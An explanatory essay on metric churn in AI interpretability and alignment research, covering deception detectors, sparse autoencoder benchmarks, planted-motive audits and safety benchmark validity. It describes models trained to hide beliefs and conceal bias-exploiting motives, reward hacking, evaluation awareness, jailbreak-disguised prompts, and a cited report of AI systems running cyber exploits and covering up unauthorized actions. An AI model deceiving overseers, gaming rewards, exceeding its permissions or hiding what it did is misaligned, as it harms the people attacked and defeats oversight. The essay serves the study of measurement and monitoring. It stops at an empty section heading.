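# Do Changing AI Safety Metrics Show a Maturing Science or an Undefined Goal?

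## What is a safety metric, and what could its replacement mean?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models, says on its page *Alignment* that the goal is to ensure future models remain helpful, honest and harmless. The related field of interpretability studies what happens inside a model as it turns input text into output text. A large language model is a network of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and its makers cannot simply read off why it gave a particular answer. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes the original ambition of Anthropic's interpretability team as taking such networks apart into understandable components and explaining how the components together produce behaviour.

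Researchers in both fields measure progress with metrics, which are rules that turn observations of a model or a research tool into a score. They often replace or redefine these metrics, a habit called metric churn. Some observers see it as the ordinary improvement of measurement in a young science, while others suspect that nobody has said what the metrics are supposed to measure.

### From target to score

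A target is the property researchers want to know about, such as whether a model is aligned or whether it is lying. They can't measure the target directly, so they choose a proxy, something observable that they expect to correlate with it. A metric specifies how to count the proxy, and applying the metric to a particular system gives a score.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe a similar chain, which they adapt from the social sciences. Their example is text that demeans social groups. People mean many things by that phrase, so the researcher first defines it explicitly by specifying which groups and which patterns of language count, such as equating a group with an animal. The researcher then chooses an instrument, perhaps a team of trained annotators who count the patterns in a model's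 output. Separating these steps lets people debate whether the definition captures what they care about without also debating whether the instrument captures the definition. Much of the disagreement over metric churn is about which of these two questions a replacement was meant to settle.

A lie detector for language models shows how the chain can break. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a plain admission of lying ("I know this, but I should deny it"). These admissions are a convenient proxy for lying. Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts, of which 50 are honest, 30 contain a lie the model admits, and 20 contain a lie it doesn't admit. The researcher labels only the 30 admitted lies as lies and scores detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest transcripts cleared.

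| Detector | Score against labels taken from admissions | Score against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flags only admitted lies | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Flags every lie | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labels of this kind cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of *verbal* deception. The better detector comes second in the table because every nonverbal deception it catches is counted as a false alarm.

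Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report something similar in *Did you lie?*, from an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained 13 models to hide a belief or a habit. One, for instance, assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure that the models really held the beliefs they denied, the team looked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while three detectors that did not read it scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of the judge's lead to their checking procedure, which favoured models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

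The team lacked independent ground truth, the known correct answer against which to check a metric. Ground truth is easy to get for a spelling test, but establishing it for lying is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. More generally, according to Wallach and colleagues, abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everyone agrees, so researchers have to gather indirect evidence that a measurement is sound.

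Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure (psychologists call the target a "construct"). In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) adopt a demanding version, in which a test is valid only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A metric can return the same number every time and still measure something else, so, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts it, reliability is necessary but insufficient for validity.

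An operational definition states which procedure, with which result, would show that the target is present. Having one would settle much of the dispute about AI metrics. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Philosophers now regard that position as extreme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), but the dispute about AI metrics does not depend on it. Someone can think that "aligned" means more than any test could capture and still ask what test result would persuade a reasonable person that a model is aligned.

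### Goodhart's law

Even a good proxy can go bad with use. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the familiar general wording to Marilyn Strathern: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. ("Target" in her sentence means the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary used here is the metric.)

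The mechanism is selection. Let G be how much of the target a system really has, M its score, and ξ the discrepancy between the two. Among ordinary systems, high M mostly goes with high G. But selecting for high M favours systems with a large ξ as well as those with a high G, and the stronger the selection, the more the systems with a large ξ can dominate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome to how often extreme values of ξ occur compared with extreme values of G. As extreme values of ξ become relatively more common, the correlation between score and target among the top scorers falls to zero, and further optimisation is useless. Beyond that point the correlation turns negative, and each gain in the score lowers G on average.

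Training runs give a clear example of a useless metric. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained on legal reasoning, used a proxy reward based on surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed around zero. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a high proxy reward does accompany real quality early in training, so a researcher who validates a metric at that stage may find nothing wrong with it.

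### Five reasons for dropping a metric

Researchers give up a metric because it saturates, it proves noisy or invalid, someone or something games it, the systems it measures change, or the aim changes. These reasons differ in how they bear on whether AI safety is a maturing science or has an undefined goal.

A metric saturates when nearly every system scores near the top, so the score no longer separates them. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a suite of tests for language models, and found four datasets that could plausibly measure the refusal of harmful requests. In three of them, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. Saturation is mild evidence of refinement, since a pressure gauge that runs off its scale needs a longer scale, not a new concept of pressure. The evidence is only mild because a field with a settled operational definition might have treated a full score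 as success. Researchers who respond by writing a harder test are conceding that passing the old one never showed that a system had the property they wanted to measure.

Replacing a metric because it is noisy or invalid is stronger evidence of refinement, since finding those faults requires something to check the metric against. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard tests for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of features that researchers hope are meaningful. Chanin repeated measurements to see how much they varied, compared scores with the right answers in artificial cases, and advised against any further use of two of the metrics. Sometimes a benchmark can only be checked against other benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares 56 benchmarks, reports that one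 supposed measure of bias ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do. That is a good reason to distrust the measure but weaker evidence of a stable target behind it, since few if any of the benchmarks in the comparison have a validated link to bias either. Plenty of noise may also go unnoticed, since only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers in a review cited by *EvalSafetyGap* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

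Discovering that a metric has been gamed supports neither reading, because Goodhart's law applies to both clear and vague targets. In the legal training run, the proxy diverged from the true reward even though the experimenters could compute that reward.

The same goes for changes in the systems. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The detector that relies on written admissions would lose value with the newer models even if everybody agreed on what a lie is. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil a metric in a similar way.

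A change in the aim itself suggests, but does not prove, that the target was undefined. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems directly useful for safety, with progress measured on proxy tasks. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. If there had been an agreed test for whether a model is understood, we would expect these announcements to include the field's progress on it. But a team may also abandon a clear goal because it is too hard or too slow to reach, and Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency.

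### Two readings and a mixed view

The refinement reading holds that the target is real and stable and that the measures of it are improving. On this view, metrics change because researchers are learning. They discard a metric when they find a specific fault in it, which they could hardly do without some understanding of the target that is independent of the metric. Bridgman's own laboratory work is a model of such refinement. When he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, the existing gauges broke down, and he had to devise one new measure after another. He required each new operation to give the same numbers as the old one, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. A defender of this reading can add that definitions sharpen along with instruments, so researchers should not need a finished definition at the outset. Wallach and colleagues treat moving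 back and forth between the two as normal practice. Scientists also cannot always foresee where a great advance will lead. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

On the undefined-target reading, safety metrics keep changing because there is no agreement on what procedure and result would show that a system is safe. If so, no metric can be definitely wrong. Its replacement may be more precise but measure something different, so the scores do not add up to progress. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists alignment and interpretability among attributes that are at best partially overlapping or ill-defined. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) finds a similar complaint across about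 100 critical studies, that nobody can say whether a benchmark succeeds without a clear definition of what it measures. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how severe a harm would be. It adds that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

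Lie detection shows why better instruments might not help. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer along with stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. A more sensitive detector can't settle whether the model was lying until someone decides whether playing a liar counts as lying. Smith and colleagues also allow that, in the worst case, the beliefs and goals of current models are underdetermined, meaning that there may be no fact for a detector to find.

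A mixed view between these holds that some safety targets have workable definitions and others do not, so each change of metric has to be judged by its target. "Refuses requests for help with weapons" looks like a property one could define and test, much more than "is safe" does. Stewart and colleagues take roughly this position when they call construct validity tractable "one level down" from the overall safety score. They tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how 81 models answered 398 items from HarmBench, the one refusal dataset in the suite that had not saturated, and the result was unfavourable. A statistical model with three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, predicted held-out answers clearly better than any model with one ability (an error of 0.258 against 0.322 at best).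 So even a target as narrow as refusing harmful requests may turn out to be several. On the mixed view, this is still an advance because the question could be tested and answered.

The choice between the readings matters for forecasting success, because a forecast needs an event that people will recognise when it happens. Of two goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one had a clearer test of completion than the other. The clearer goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of finding ways round the company's safeguards that matched or exceeded what outside participants in its bug bounties had found. Anthropic declared it complete on October 6, 2026, after an automated system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The other goal, due on October 1, 2026, was to uphold the document that describes how its Claude models should behave.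 Anthropic carried out some of the goal's several concrete tasks, but on October 19 it retired the goal in its current form while it reflected on "which goals are most effective for alignment". Anthropic set and judged both goals itself, and even the clearer one left some room for interpretation, since it named chemical and biological weapons but the comparison covered only biological ones.

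## Which interpretability metrics were replaced, and why?

Interpretability researchers first judged progress by how interpretable single neurons were, then by how accurately a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reconstruct a model's activations, and more recently by whether a tool helps someone do a task. Most of the older metrics are still used as one score among several or as training objectives, but researchers no longer use them to decide what counts as an advance.

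### Ratings of neurons and features

The oldest metric is a researcher's judgement of whether the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have something in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work of this kind from 2015 and 2016, in which researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. How recognisable a neuron's role looked was a proxy for understanding the network.

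Many individual neurons were hard to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and early researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model they studied most. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the neurons into features, and rated the features instead. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence and that most neurons are understandable.

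None of the five reasons for dropping a metric fits this step well. The ratings worked, in that they gave neurons a low score, and researchers responded by rating SAE features instead. That is a sensible use of a metric, but the scores before and after the change are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of a network's neurons that are readable and the second is the share of an SAE's features that are.

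SAEs can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to rate, so researchers had language models rate them instead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind, describe the standard procedure, which follows a 2023 method by Bills and colleagues. A language model reads passages that activate a feature to different degrees, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a description of what the feature responds to. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly each of a set of unlabelled passages activates the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the real activations, so a feature scores well if a short description predicts its activations.

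These automated ratings were never the main metric for long. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe that the ratings often fail to distinguish one SAE design from another, and that papers on new designs tended to report them as secondary or inconclusive results. In terms of the five reasons, the ratings were too noisy to rank the SAE designs researchers wanted to compare.

They also have validity problems. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an extreme case to show how the average over all features can mislead. To illustrate with numbers, suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, and 99,000 of them each respond to one particular pair of words and score 0.9 for interpretability. The other 1,000 are unreadable and score 0, but they fire on every word and do nearly all the reconstruction. The plain average is 0.89. If a typical word activates one readable feature and all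 1,000 unreadable ones, an average weighted by how often each feature fires is below 0.001. The team recommends reporting the weighted average as well.

An explanation may get a good rating even if the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. A plausible description of a feature in a trained network may still be right, but it is evidence of understanding only to the extent that it is better than what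 the same method produces from a random network.

### Sparsity against reconstruction

By 2024 the leading metric was a trade-off between two quantities, and it needs a little mathematics. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces an activation x, a long list of numbers. The SAE's encoder turns x into an even longer list h of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

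h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the basic design, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Raising λ makes the SAE use fewer features and reconstruct x less accurately.

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in h, usually averaged over many tokens. It is a proxy for simplicity, since a low L0 means that a person has only a few features to read for each token.

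Loss recovered is a proxy for faithfulness, that is, for how well the SAE preserves what the model really computes. Let H_orig be the model's ordinary prediction loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Let H* be the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace it. Then

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

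Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 when intact, 2.5 with the reconstruction substituted for the activation, and 12.0 with the activation set to zero. Loss recovered is then (2.5 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0) = 0.95. A score of 1 means the substitution did not increase the loss, and a score of 0 means it increased the loss as much as zeroing the activation. Researchers plotted this score, or the reconstruction error itself, against L0, and counted a new SAE design as progress if it did better than older designs at the same L0.

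Reconstruction and sparsity were attractive metrics because anyone could compute them without knowing a language model's true features. Karvonen and colleagues explain that nobody has a list of those features to check a sparse autoencoder against, and that maximising reconstruction at a given sparsity did yield features people could interpret.

But a score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because deleting an entire activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq also objected to the linear scale, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.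 Yet the formula gives the more harmful rise a better score. With H₀ at 12 in both cases, loss recovered is 0.952 for the rise from 1.5 and 0.933 for the rise from 4.5.

A different baseline or scale could fix much of this. In the replies, the researcher Leo Gao supported measuring the damage as lost computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed with the criticism but thought that conversion would be hard in practice. He also acknowledged a problem broader than one faulty formula: "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

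Sparsity has a deeper problem, which comes from optimising for it. Suppose a model represents the concepts "pig" and "mammal". An SAE with one feature for each must activate both whenever the text mentions a pig. It can activate just one if it instead learns a feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. This lowers L0 and need not worsen reconstruction, but the mammal feature now has a gap that nobody reading its description would expect. Researchers call this feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S but misses an arbitrary 5% of them. In the limit, an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature, achieving perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 but explaining nothing.

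The trade-off stopped being the leading metric partly because it was invalid and partly because it was gamed. The gaming didn't require any researcher to cheat, because training minimises a penalty for using features, and absorption is an easy way to reduce that penalty.

### Eight scores in place of one curve

SAEBench was the most systematic attempt to replace the trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight metrics, including loss recovered. They kept the sparsity–reconstruction curve, which they regard as "necessary but not sufficient".

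| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How accurately a language model predicts, from its own description of a feature, which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one feature, or a few, can identify a concept that the researchers chose, such as sentiment |
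| Feature absorption | How far the main features for a first letter miss words that other features have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave its language alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
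| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the features for one category harms recognition of that category alone |

The Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at several nested levels, gave the most telling result. It did slightly worse than the leading designs on the old curve, but at the usual levels of sparsity it came top on five of the eight metrics, including absorption. A researcher who looked only at the curve would have passed over it. When the team increased the number of features from about 4,000 to about 65,000, the two older metrics, loss recovered and the automated ratings, generally improved for every design, which would have looked like steady progress to anyone using only those metrics. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

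These results favour the refinement reading. The researchers had a specific complaint about the old metric, built measures that could detect the fault it missed, and found SAE designs that reduced that fault. But Karvonen and colleagues also report weaknesses in the new measures. Several depend on concepts that researchers have already labelled, which are a tiny part of what a model represents. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, and simple methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. Matryoshka's advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly. Chanin later audited the suite and advised against using two of its metrics.

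Karvonen and colleagues also decline to combine the eight scores, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary. This is reasonable for a tool with several uses, just as a doctor does not add a patient's temperature to their blood pressure. But doctors know roughly which values are dangerous, and SAEBench has no equivalent thresholds. It can show that one SAE is better than another at a given task, but when its metrics disagree, users have to choose based on their purpose.

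### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

Comparing SAEs with one another cannot show whether any of them is useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested them on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's raw activations and learns from labelled examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few clean SAE features to learn fewer accidental patterns and so be more accurate on prompts unlike its training data.

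They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. To make the test harder, they disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks (wordings meant to bypass a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. They also turned some alarming text into harmless requests, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing.

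The prediction was wrong. The ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features could fit it, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. With DeepMind's original SAEs, this lowered the probes' scores by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The difference bears directly on reconstruction as a metric, because what the reconstruction lost mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor would be most needed.

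Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several apparent strengths of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), such as exposing flaws in a dataset. They report in a post on the same research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that SAE probes do not consistently beat the alternatives in difficult conditions. They suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

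It is less clear what failing such a task implies about SAEs. The task measures usefulness for one job, and a tool can fail it for reasons that have little to do with whether it describes the model correctly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a perfect SAE would fail too. Or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The team became less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat the probes. The SAEs had also helped the probes. Through one SAE feature, the team found that only the harmless examples contained questions, and it removed that clue before training the probes.

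### What error would be low enough?

In December 2025, the DeepMind team looked back on its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for an interpretable version of any activation. They had designed SAEs with better loss recovered at a given sparsity and shown that the method could be scaled to the largest models without breaking. But in the six months after the paper that drew them to SAEs, they learned little about whether their hope was realistic.

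They explain that they did not know how to interpret the score. Zero error would have been wonderful but was not realistic. Of an error that was lower than before but still above zero, they ask, "What error do we need"? They could not tell from a given error what an SAE could do.

This complaint differs from Bushnaq's. A better baseline or a logarithmic scale would make loss recovered more accurate, but it would not show whether 0.95 is enough to catch a model that is hiding something. To determine that, someone has to say what the reconstruction is for. Of the episodes in this history, this one best supports the view that the goal is undefined, because a capable team spent months trying to improve a number without identifying a result that would show whether they had succeeded or failed.

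The same team then found tests that could prove them wrong. They had predicted that sparse probes would generalise better, but this proved largely false, and they cut back their work on SAEs. They doubt they could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores. They still consider SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it knows facts about a person or place. Their new rule is to tie each project to a fixed goal and a task that measures progress towards it. They reject reconstruction error as such a task because they see no clear goal behind it.

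The team replaced the metric for two of the five reasons: it was invalid as a guide to usefulness, and the team's aim changed. The team says that measuring on tasks helped change its mind about the aim, which supports reading the change as refinement. That case would be weaker if the team had changed its aim first and then looked for a metric to match.

### Finding a planted motive

The linear probe already scored close to the maximum on the harmful-intent task, so researchers could learn little more from the task. It also required them to know what they were looking for, and the most worrying faults in a model may be ones that nobody has thought of.

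In an audit with a planted behaviour, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive, and an auditor who does not know the motive tries to discover it. The metric is the share of audits that succeed, used as a proxy for the ability to find out what is wrong with a model whose faults are unknown. These audits have ground truth because the researchers know what they planted. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that researchers have become better at deliberately training safety-relevant behaviour into models. This progress helped make such audits possible.

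In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used an audit to test a new tool from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other reconstructs the activation from the English alone. They are trained together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

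The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to please its graders. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI systems during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it lacked knowledge of the original version of the game. In different runs, the agent could talk to the audited model, use an NLA or an SAE, or search the training data. The team trained both tools on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

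To win, an auditor had to show that the target knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon; listing odd habits was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

A success rate of 15% is easier to interpret than a loss recovered of 0.95, because it means the auditor missed the motive in 85% of attempts. Somebody still has to decide what rate would be good enough, but people can argue about that in terms of motives found and missed.

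The result is narrower than the headline. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found, but mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. When auditors could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs applied to a later layer of the model identified particular biases but not the idea that connected them. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. A motive that researchers planted may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

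The scoring rule also changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from the rubric of an earlier version of the game, which they found gave too little credit to auditors who discovered the target's knowledge in its internal activity rather than its training data. They added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automated grader matched their judgements, before freezing it. This was a reasonable repair of an invalid metric, but it favours the kind of evidence that NLAs supply. The auditor model changed too, so the new success rates are not comparable with the old ones.

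### Testing a tool when the truth is hidden

Outside such games, researchers usually haven't planted anything to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged responses to 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations on its Claude website.

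Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. They made test prompts more realistic, which should reduce suspicion, and pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of a test. The measure generally changed as they predicted, although some differences for realistic prompts were within the noise. These results support comparing conditions, but the team acknowledges that they don't calibrate the measure, so a figure of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. In one scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed in writing.

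This work still uses reconstruction error, but now as the tool's training objective. The team reports it as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a tool that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. As the score rose during training, the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test).

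However, good reconstruction does not guarantee that the text makes sense. In some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved, so the team now begins by training the NLA on summaries that Claude writes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, when first trained on implausible statements instead, reconstructed activations nearly as well as the usual kind, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

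### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey, the team now focuses on monitoring misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Another reason is that methods that read only a model's outputs may miss unwritten reasoning in newer models. Lindsey also points out that Claude and other systems have already carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have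 tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and that somebody has to find out why and explain it publicly.

The aim has changed, and so have the systems. The difficulty of the old goal and the urgency of the new ones both contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

The new work sometimes has an outside check that the old goal lacked. During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from little evidence that the user's native language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

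## Which alignment metrics were replaced, and why?

Alignment researchers first scored models on what they say and later on what they do. They began with questions about truth and ethics, and with harmful requests that a model should refuse. They then tested models in staged situations as agents, which use tools and act on their own. Most recently, they have measured how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. The older tests are still used, but as one kind of evidence among several. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and the limits of each.

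### Questions about truth and ethics

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. ETHICS tests how models judge everyday moral situations. Such tests are cheap to run, and a rising score seems to show that models are becoming safer.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether the scores reveal anything beyond a model's general ability. (Safetywashing is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.) They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the resulting matrix B, each row is a model and each column a test. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that spreads the models out most. The capability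 score of model i is then

capabilityᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Ren and colleagues gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' capability test results. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability and safety scores, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They treated a correlation below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

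| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model judges everyday moral situations correctly | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | A language model likes its answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
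| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

By this standard, TruthfulQA measured much the same thing as a capability test. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the speaker believes, so a model that learns more facts will give more true answers without becoming any more honest. Yet researchers commonly used TruthfulQA in experiments on deception.

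The negative figures are at least as important. Ren and colleagues count them as low correlations, since nobody could present a bigger model as progress on a test where bigger models do worse. But −66.8% is a strong correlation, and it means that the more capable models of the time tended to flatter users more.

The study also shows how a good target can be measured with a bad formula. A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. Two common scores for this are the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and the root-mean-square calibration error. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. Suppose one model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, and its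 Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another model gets 95% right but always states 80%. Its calibration error is 0.15, but its Brier score is better (lower), at 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.07. Switching from the Brier score to calibration error when comparing models is clearly a refinement, because the target stays the same and simple algebra shows what was wrong with the old formula.

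The inference is weaker for TruthfulQA and ETHICS. A correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark measures nothing else, since companies that build larger models may also work harder on safety, and some kinds of safety improve with competence. With only 26 models in the sample, a correlation of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0% to 70%, so low and high correlations are hard to tell apart. The models are also old. The strongest one whose capability scores the paper lists was Mixtral 8x22B.

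*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* supports the general warning, because it finds that a supposed measure of bias behaves like a reasoning test. Scores on tests of behaviour, however, do not rise or fall steadily with capability, as results for recent agents show.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

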